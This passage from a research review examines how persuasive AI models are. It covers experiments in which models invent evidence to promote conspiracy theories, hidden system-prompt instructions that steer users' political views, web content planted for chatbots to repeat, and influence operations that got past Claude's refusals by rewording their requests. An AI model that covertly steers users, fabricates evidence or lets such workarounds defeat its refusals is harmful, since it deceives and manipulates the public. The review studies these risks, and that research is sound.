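Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 72% and 82%. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the persuasive effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations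 were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims did not predict extra persuasion in any of the three studies once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods more likely appeared because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes gets some of them wrong.

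Listeners are poor at detecting false claims. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The first well-known result of this kind was encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth and was still lower two months later, although many psychologists had thought that evidence could not change such believers' minds.

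If evidence persuades whether or not it is true, a model should also be able to spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it.

After researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards, it raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version had about the same effect in both directions, so its safeguards made no real difference. However, arguments against conspiracy theories produced more large changes, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

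The researchers then instructed the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief in the conspiracy theory about as well, but arguing for the theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of those conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it. In the rest it still had some success, because true statements can mislead when someone selects them carefully and leaves out the context. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a conversation may find no errors.

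A last experiment used four newer models, with explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for the conspiracy | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to support it, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this use. Of the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims was, if anything, the most persuasive. This is further evidence against the idea that lying makes these models persuasive.

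Two findings make the result less alarming. When a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level, though a real deceiver would not supply the correction. People were also more cautious in public than in private. After talking to a model that argued against the theory, far fewer participants said they would share a post supporting it, and far more said they would share one opposing it. Models that promoted the theory had much less effect on what people said they would share, which matters for a campaign that relies on readers to spread its claims.

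### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. They had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as a signatory, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

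The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. The effect is large, but signing a petition takes little effort.

The researchers also found that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the second study, telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Telling the model it could combine all the techniques raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

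This limits the information-density explanation, which accounts for changes of mind much better than it accounts for action. It also suggests that AI could help an operator who only wants to get people to act on views they already hold.

The claim that the two effects are unrelated is tentative because it rests on comparing 15 versions of the AI in one study and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The eight strategies in the second study also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

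Information about the consequences of an action may work better than information about the issue. In their last experiment with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

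### Labels and suspicion of bias

One proposed defence is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. The evidence that this works is mixed and mostly discouraging. Rogiers and colleagues mention research in which labels reduced the effect of AI-written arguments, while Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work in which labels made no difference.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive with participants who had first read a short message saying that it was biased against their side.

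Hugo Mercier argues that people judge a speaker by competence and motives, which would explain the difference. Readers learn little about either from being told that an AI wrote a message, and may even take it as a sign of competence. A warning that the AI is biased gives them a reason to doubt its motives. But the warning works whether or not the model is telling the truth. A politician who convinces supporters that chatbots are hostile protects them from manipulation, but also makes them less likely to accept a chatbot's corrections when they are wrong.

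In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Political ideology and age made no reliable difference.

### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues found that when a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views on a political issue, between 36% and 42% of the change remained a month later.

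The contest with human experts had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is small, but people who had only been humouring the researchers would probably not have kept their new answers for so long. When people received another £1 about four and a half months after being asked to donate, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

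These figures measure the effect of a single conversation, or at most one on each of several issues. Talking to a chatbot every day might renew the effect each time it fades. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues does not settle this, because its chatbot only slipped arguments into conversations about other things.

### What paid attention leaves out

The researchers paid people to take part, so these experiments can't show how many people a persuasive chatbot would reach. David Rand, who worked on several of these studies, gives the same caution in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). People who would agree to a long political chat are probably also unusually interested in politics and harder to persuade.

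In the study of 707 issues, participants' attention was not entirely forced, since they could stop after two turns without losing pay and took seven on average. But they had set the time aside, and the design didn't include notifications from friends or rival campaigns, or anyone arguing the other side. In an election, an opponent with the same technology would respond, and we don't know how much of each side's effect would remain.

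The experiments could also underestimate how persuasive AI can be. Participants met an unfamiliar chatbot that argued about an issue they hadn't chosen. Outside the laboratory, people bring their own questions to a system they may have relied on for months, often when they are undecided and want an answer. They may be easier to persuade than paid participants, but these experiments can't show by how much.

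## How much AI persuades people in ordinary use

A chatbot can only change people's minds about subjects that come up, and in ordinary use politics rarely does. When researchers built a chatbot for everyday tasks and had it quietly argue against its users' views for eight weeks, the users' opinions hardly changed. AI can also reach people through the software they write with, the web pages that chatbots cite and fake accounts on forums, but there is less evidence on these routes.

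### Eight weeks of quiet arguments

Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up to use a new chatbot with web search, voice and other common features. For four weeks they got used to it by doing small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or looking up economic data. Those who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

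The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the covert group of 1,422, they added a paragraph to the chatbot's system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see. This paragraph instructed the model to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or similar subjects. The model was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it would seem natural. The other two groups used the chatbot without this paragraph, and people in one of those groups had a single open argument about basic income at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

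The researchers chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading users, since few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into many everyday conversations. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then put an economics story in every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen basic income mentioned at least once, but it came up in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

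The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation (0.36 SD).

### Why the effect was so small

The obvious explanation is that many people never received the message. To correct for this, Velez and colleagues did not use the 60% who saw basic income mentioned. They counted only people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side at least once. Being in the covert group raised that share by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey, so the corrected effect is

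0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

or 0.068 before rounding. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone with whom the chatbot never argued its side, which seems reasonable. The corrected figure is still less than a fifth of 0.36, so the correction closes only about a tenth of the gap between the covert arguments and the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues think the rest of the gap exists because a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. In a typical covert conversation where basic income came up, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation. This fits the evidence that conversations persuade partly by presenting many facts.

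In the same experiment, the third of users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings heard about 1.9 arguments each, compared with about 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. This is only weak evidence that hearing more arguments makes no difference. If each argument had the same effect, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the second, which is too small a difference for this experiment to detect reliably.

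The effect may also have faded quickly. Among people who had a conversation that offered an opening for basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert instruction moved attitudes by about 0.1 SD. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers looked at this group only after seeing the results, and these people might differ from other users in other ways.

The best support for the idea that passing remarks have little persuasive effect comes from a test on the same platform before the main experiment. The researchers gave some users a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, gave the others one that presented both sides, and paid everyone to discuss social media with their chatbot. The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks.

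A hidden instruction can work reasonably well when the user is already discussing its subject. A company that wanted to influence its users would do better to wait for them to ask about a subject than to keep bringing it up, and the answers would also look less suspicious.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to say their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 SD. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company doing this might drive customers away, and that arguing harder would make the persuasion easier to detect. The persuasion was far more obvious in the open conversation, which did change minds. Ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade were 1.55 SD higher for that conversation than for a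 chat about autumn.

The commercial threat is less certain than this suggests. The covert group did not trust the chatbot measurably less or send it measurably fewer messages during the eight weeks. People also often keep using a product they have complained about, especially if it holds years of their conversations.

Other features of the study could have made the effect larger or smaller than it would be in practice. Participants had to hold ten conversations a week to get paid, and the researchers added features to steer them towards economics, so they probably heard more arguments than ordinary users would. The same arguments would probably have had even less effect on a more partisan issue. But participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, and they had used the chatbot for only a month. The instruction was deliberately mild, and the models had no extra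 training in persuasion. A company could also favour certain sources in its search results, which the study did not test.

### The price of an audience

A political campaign or a foreign government usually has no popular chatbot of its own, so it first has to get people to talk to one. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person (the "receive" step) by the chance that the message persuades that person (the "accept" step).

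To get the first number, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat and recorded what each conversation cost. To get the second, they ran two experiments with 10,417 people, in which a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. In the experiment with a follow-up, support for lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants was still about 5 percentage points higher after five weeks, whether people had talked to the chatbot or watched a video.

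| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues reduced the video's effect but not the chatbot's. They cut the video's effect to 1% of what they had measured because people pay less attention to advertisements at home than in an experiment. They had asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain in real life, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%, which would bring the video's cost down to about $7 per persuaded voter. Cutting the chatbot's effect to 14% as well would raise its cost to between $340 and $530.

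That probably underestimates the chatbot, because someone who has typed a reply is at least paying attention. But people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than paid participants, so some reduction is surely right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their figures don't show that chatbots are the cheaper method.

Their chatbot was also not very persuasive by the standards of late 2026. It typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the AI that beat the elite debaters wrote in a single reply. A more persuasive model would lower the cost per voter, but it would not by itself get more people to start a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 wrote at least two messages.

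### How often people talk politics with chatbots

A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, but the chatbot can influence users' political views only when politics comes up. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for.

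These figures rise steeply when people vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in contests that get little publicity, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters know least about those contests, and a biased answer would probably have the most influence there.

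The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such voter, a Californian choosing among 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot and asked Claude to suggest the candidates closest to his values. Because he had asked for the advice, he had no reason to be wary of it, as he might be of a leaflet.

Other data also suggest that such requests are a small part of political use. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower category, which made up about half a percent of American conversations in April and May 2026. Only 3% of the conversations in that category ended in advice or a recommendation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined public collections of chatbot conversations and found that 89.5% of users' requests on political subjects were to find information, write or process documents.

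Claude's users are not typical, however. A Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026) found that 44% of American adults had used ChatGPT and only 6% had used Claude. A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. Someone who has 500 conversations with a chatbot in a year and asks about an election once adds almost nothing to the percentages above, but that one answer could affect a vote. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of American adults get news from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, found that 56% never use chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% might.

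Many people also read AI-written text about politics without opening a chatbot. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 62% of respondents would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates. Google often puts an AI summary above its results, though it is unclear how many political searches produce one.

### When a company steers its own chatbot

The best-known case of steering came in May 2025, when Grok suddenly started talking about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Elon Musk's company xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing the prompts so that outsiders could check them.

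The episode showed how easy it is to steer a model. One change to the instructions altered the answers that a very large number of people received, without retraining the model. It was inept as persuasion, since users noticed almost at once because the claims appeared in conversations about baseball.

An earlier change to Grok's instructions was less conspicuous. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. It had taken effect only when someone asked about misinformation, so it never produced an answer that was obviously out of place. Users found it because they could get Grok to reveal its instructions. A company could instead train the same preference into a model, leaving no written instruction for users to find.

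Outsiders could still look for such a preference by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and checking whether its answers change. Velez and colleagues recommend audits of this kind. These audits would be better at detecting a sudden change than a bias that had been there from the start, because auditors looking for the latter would have to agree on what an unbiased answer looks like.

### Writing assistants that take a side

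Some AI software suggests the next few words as a person types. If the suggestions favour one side of an issue, the writer may argue for something they did not believe at the start. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that favoured one side. Those with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had also moved towards it.

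In a later pair of experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others found the same kind of shift on issues such as the death penalty. Suggestions that appeared as people typed influenced them more than similar text they only read. Perhaps people come to believe an argument partly because they have just made it themselves. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

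That last result is worrying because a warning about bias did make ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. People may argue back when a chatbot tries to convince them, but an autocomplete suggestion hardly looks like an argument.

Writing assistants also avoid part of the problem that made the covert chatbot fail, since they do not need to change the subject. But they can influence a person only when that person is writing about a disputed issue, and most emails do not discuss issues like the death penalty. The researchers chose the topic and measured opinions soon afterwards, so we don't know how often writing assistants change opinions in ordinary work or how long the changes last.

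### Planting material for chatbots to repeat

Someone who does not control a chatbot can still try to influence its answers by putting false claims on a web page. A developer may include the page in the chatbot's training data, or the chatbot may find the page when it searches the web to answer a question. The second route is much faster, and it is easier to observe because the chatbot often links to the page.

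The main suspect is a group of websites, often called the Pravda network, that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the group in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The network publishes millions of articles a year, but its sites are clumsy and have few human readers, so researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested that it might really be aimed at the software that collects text for AI models.

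How well this works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten chatbots tested on 15 false claims spread by the network repeated them in about 33% of answers. Later that year *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, reported that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and cited the network in 8%, sometimes to debunk it.

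Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request a propagandist might make. Someone who asks a chatbot to write propaganda is not deceived by the result, but these answers raise the average. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mostly when asked about obscure claims that reputable sources had not covered. They concluded that the chatbots did this because other information was lacking, and that there was little sign that anyone had successfully manipulated them.

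The distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because an operator can create such a gap by inventing a claim that, for a few days, may appear only on its own websites. Flooding the web with copies seems to achieve much less on well-covered subjects.

Both tests also use questions that the researchers wrote. Neither measures how many real users ask about these claims or believe the answers, so the 33% figure is not an estimate of the share of people the network misleads. That share is likely far smaller. Political campaigns have begun to use the same method as propaganda sites, formatting their own material so that chatbots will use it.

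### AI accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there over about four months.

According to the researchers' draft, between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, compared with about 3% of comments by ordinary users. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts to help tailor the reply. Tailored replies earned a delta 18% of the time, barely more than the 17% for replies written without this information, which is consistent with the survey experiments on personal data.

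The forum is a more natural setting than a paid survey, and its members did not know they were arguing with an AI. But they had come to have their opinions challenged, so they were far from a typical audience. The comparison with human users is also weak, because the researchers did not assign posts at random to human and AI commenters. Some of the AI comments were also posted under invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers may have been persuaded by the supposed experience of these people rather than by the argument.

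None of the forum's members had agreed to take part, and its rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The results have therefore not been peer reviewed, and other researchers cannot check them against the data.

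## How organised influence operations use AI

Governments, political movements and marketing firms run fake accounts to advance their own interests, unlike the Zurich researchers, who ran theirs on Reddit to measure persuasion. Some of these groups also run news sites, front organisations and real radio stations. They now use AI at almost every stage of this work, mostly to do office work faster. But most of the operations that investigators have documented reached few real people. Those that reached more did so mainly through established broadcasters and news outlets.

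### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what we know comes from the companies whose models the operators used. These companies can read what an operator typed, including plans and drafts that the public never saw. In September 2026 Anthropic described nine operations that had used its model Claude. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two that had used ChatGPT, one run from Russia and one from Iran.

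These cases aren't a representative sample. Neither company can see what people do with a rival's model, or with an open model on their own computers. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, so they are probably more elaborate than most, but the most careful operators may never get caught. The Russians in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT to write updates for their superiors. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says this shortcut helped expose them.

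### Planning and audience research

People usually decide what an influence operation is for before they use a chatbot. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator ran a daily content operation through a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The operator gave Claude topics and pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, which Claude turned into scripts and posts. Anthropic concluded from reused templates that the operator had done most of the planning elsewhere.

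Other operations handed more of their planning to AI. Staff at three Iranian state propaganda institutions had Claude draft campaign plans, manuals and lists of targets, work that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes US senator Mark Warner, who is particularly worried about this use because it could make foreign interference more effective.

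BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, did the most ambitious audience research. It used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records, and its operators used it to find tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, work for which a campaign would once have needed several analysts.

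It is unclear how much such targeting helps. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data about the listener made a model only slightly more persuasive. But those experiments tested how to argue about a given issue. An operator who knows which issue already divides a town can choose what to argue about, and that may matter more.

### Personas and content

An operation that hides its origin has to publish under other identities, and AI models can supply names, biographies and portraits for invented people. The Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, while the Iranian operation, which OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines", used only seven invented journalists.

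People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile, had Claude learn an activist's writing style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts. They then used Claude to imitate him in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. Of Anthropic's nine cases, this one most resembles the conversations that changed people's minds in experiments. The other operations mostly produced articles and posts, which people can easily scroll past.

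AI's clearest effect has been to increase the volume of content. One person in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The stories supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, although Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. The operator intended them for video streams aimed at villagers with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The program ran with little supervision, but the operator chose the themes and the audience, and kept it running by rotating through 29 Claude accounts.

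By contrast, AI wrote little of what the Russian operation in OpenAI's report published. OpenAI named this operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a front organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired local people to do its research. These people produced much of the centre's material themselves and seem not to have known that they were working for Russians.

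The Russian operators used ChatGPT for some of their fakes, including forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a clip that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

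Models sometimes refuse this work, but in two cases refusals softened some of the content without stopping the operation. The radio operator wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to material for the Malaysian platform, the platform's builders negotiated milder wording and continued.

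### Translation

Poor English used to expose many foreign operations. The Iranian operators wrote their prompts mostly in Persian and used ChatGPT to polish their long English articles well enough that real editors accepted them. Linvill thinks this would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years ago.

Russian state media use AI in much the same way, but with professional editors involved. Anthropic banned four people who were using Claude for editorial work. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used it to turn Romanian-language news and opposition posts into Russian articles. Another used it to write articles in Latin American Spanish from material on Telegram. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it to write captions and voiceovers for live television, at least one of which went on air. The staff chose the stories and the slant, and with Claude each could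 produce far more than before.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports a similar pattern among pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026. The accounts used AI for pictures and translation, and behaved more like human users instead of flooding the site with text. The company found the accounts with its own machine-learning models, so the result depends on how well those models recognise fake accounts.

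### Distribution and source laundering

Some operators try to simulate readers for the content they produce. WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an operation called "Sneer Review", which used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments replying to them. The operation also generated complaints about a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had been widely criticised.

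That article is a simple example of source laundering, or passing a claim through several outlets until its origin disappears and it looks independently confirmed. AI makes this easier because it can rewrite the same claim for each outlet. The Malaysian platform had a fake news site that republished Russian and Chinese state media as independent Malaysian reporting. The former Sputnik editor's stories appeared in a series of Russian and Moldovan outlets, which seemed to confirm one another. In one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as fact.

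Operators also try to plant material that chatbots will cite, but the documented successes mostly depended on people. The Russian mercenary company Wagner had founded the Central African station in 2017, so it was already on the air. The operators got its material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime. The Iranian operators had to convince editors.

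Dark Clark's biggest success depended on a series of people who did not know they were helping an influence operation, and a competent forger could have achieved it without AI. By their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as a regional education authority. They asked the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews around the time of the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

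### Reporting to the client

Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and the Iranian operators also used it to write reports. Sneer Review's operators used it to draft a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. In the Central African Republic, the radio operator used Claude to write contracts requiring loyalty to the president and Russia, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator kept the criterion but gave it a neutral name.

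These reports are poor evidence that the operations succeeded. OpenAI found that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. They had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and a chatbot makes it easier to write a convincing account of work that achieved little.

The same problem arises when a firm sells influence to a client. The Malaysian platform was a commercial product, and Bogus Bylines looked to OpenAI like a contractor's work. A Kenyan operator had Claude write pro-government posts in batches of 50 and used the same template to promote shops. OpenAI also found a Russian operation that made advertisements for unlicensed gambling as well as propaganda. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* cites a 2023 prediction by researchers that language models would bring more actors into this business and encourage outsourcing. These cases fit that prediction, but nobody has counted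 how many firms do this work.

A client can't easily tell whether voters changed their minds, so a firm can sell figures that are easier to produce, such as view counts. On the Malaysian platform, users could set how many artificial views a target would get, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards showed totals in the millions for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify those totals. Even if they were accurate, they would not show that the views had won over any voters.

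### The Breakout Scale

Investigators therefore prefer to grade an operation by how far it demonstrably spread. Most use the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution before he joined OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings for the two OpenAI cases. The other ratings in this table are Anthropic's.

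| Category | How far the operation spread | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Kenyan posts |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | Malaysian platform; Bogus Bylines' comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Bangladeshi pipeline |
| 4 | Beyond social media into established news outlets | Central African radio; Bogus Bylines' articles |
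| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person took it up | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It led to a change of policy, violence or other concrete action, or posed a direct risk of violence | None |

Anthropic did not rate the Russian state-media desks. The scale fits them poorly because a state broadcaster already has an audience and does not need to break out to reach one.

The ratings also involve judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category 3 because they appeared on several channels across three platforms, although it found no sign of a wider audience. It put the Malaysian platform in Category 2, though the result was much the same.

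A high category doesn't mean that many people changed their minds. Dark Clark's category 5 rating depends heavily on the reaction of one politician, who may well have already held the same opinion of Bandera. A radio station that broadcasts propaganda every day could influence far more people and still get a 4.

### Why most operations reach so few people

These operations usually receive low ratings. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, in 2024, scored above 2, and Johnson writes that few have since. The Russian operation that also advertised gambling had 172 followers on its main account about Africa. Elaborate preparation doesn't seem to help much. The operators behind the "International Burke Institute", a fake think tank described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign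 from Russia* (2026), reached only small audiences, and the French advertising agency LKM published nearly 9,000 articles on about 70 fake news sites but drew little response.

A large follower count can be misleading because an operation may not have attracted those followers itself. OpenAI examined one operation whose main X account had 17,000 followers. The account had posted for three days in 2014 and then not again for almost a decade, so the operators had probably taken it over from someone else.

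This is probably because AI mostly makes messages cheaper to produce, while most failures come at the next step, reaching an audience. A new account has no followers, and posting ten times as much will not necessarily attract any, whereas a radio station or an established news site already has an audience. Based on 30 operations over two and a half years, OpenAI concluded that those that placed material in real outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic found that content had the widest genuine reach when state media carried it on radio or television.

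This method predates the latest models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described a Chinese operation that placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets.

The available figures don show how many people even the widest-reaching operations reached. Anthropic gives no listening figures for the Central African station, and the one post it matched exactly from Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel had about 2,000 views. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but we don't know how many of them read the articles, which often drew few comments. The figures for other operations are low partly because the companies banned some operators before they had built an audience.

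Some operators may not need to convince many people. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents research by Linvill, his colleague Patrick Warren and others, who followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. The researchers think Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. By that standard, the false recording about La Paz's water did quite well, because the government's denial probably told many Bolivians about a rumour they had never heard.

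### How many incidents involve AI

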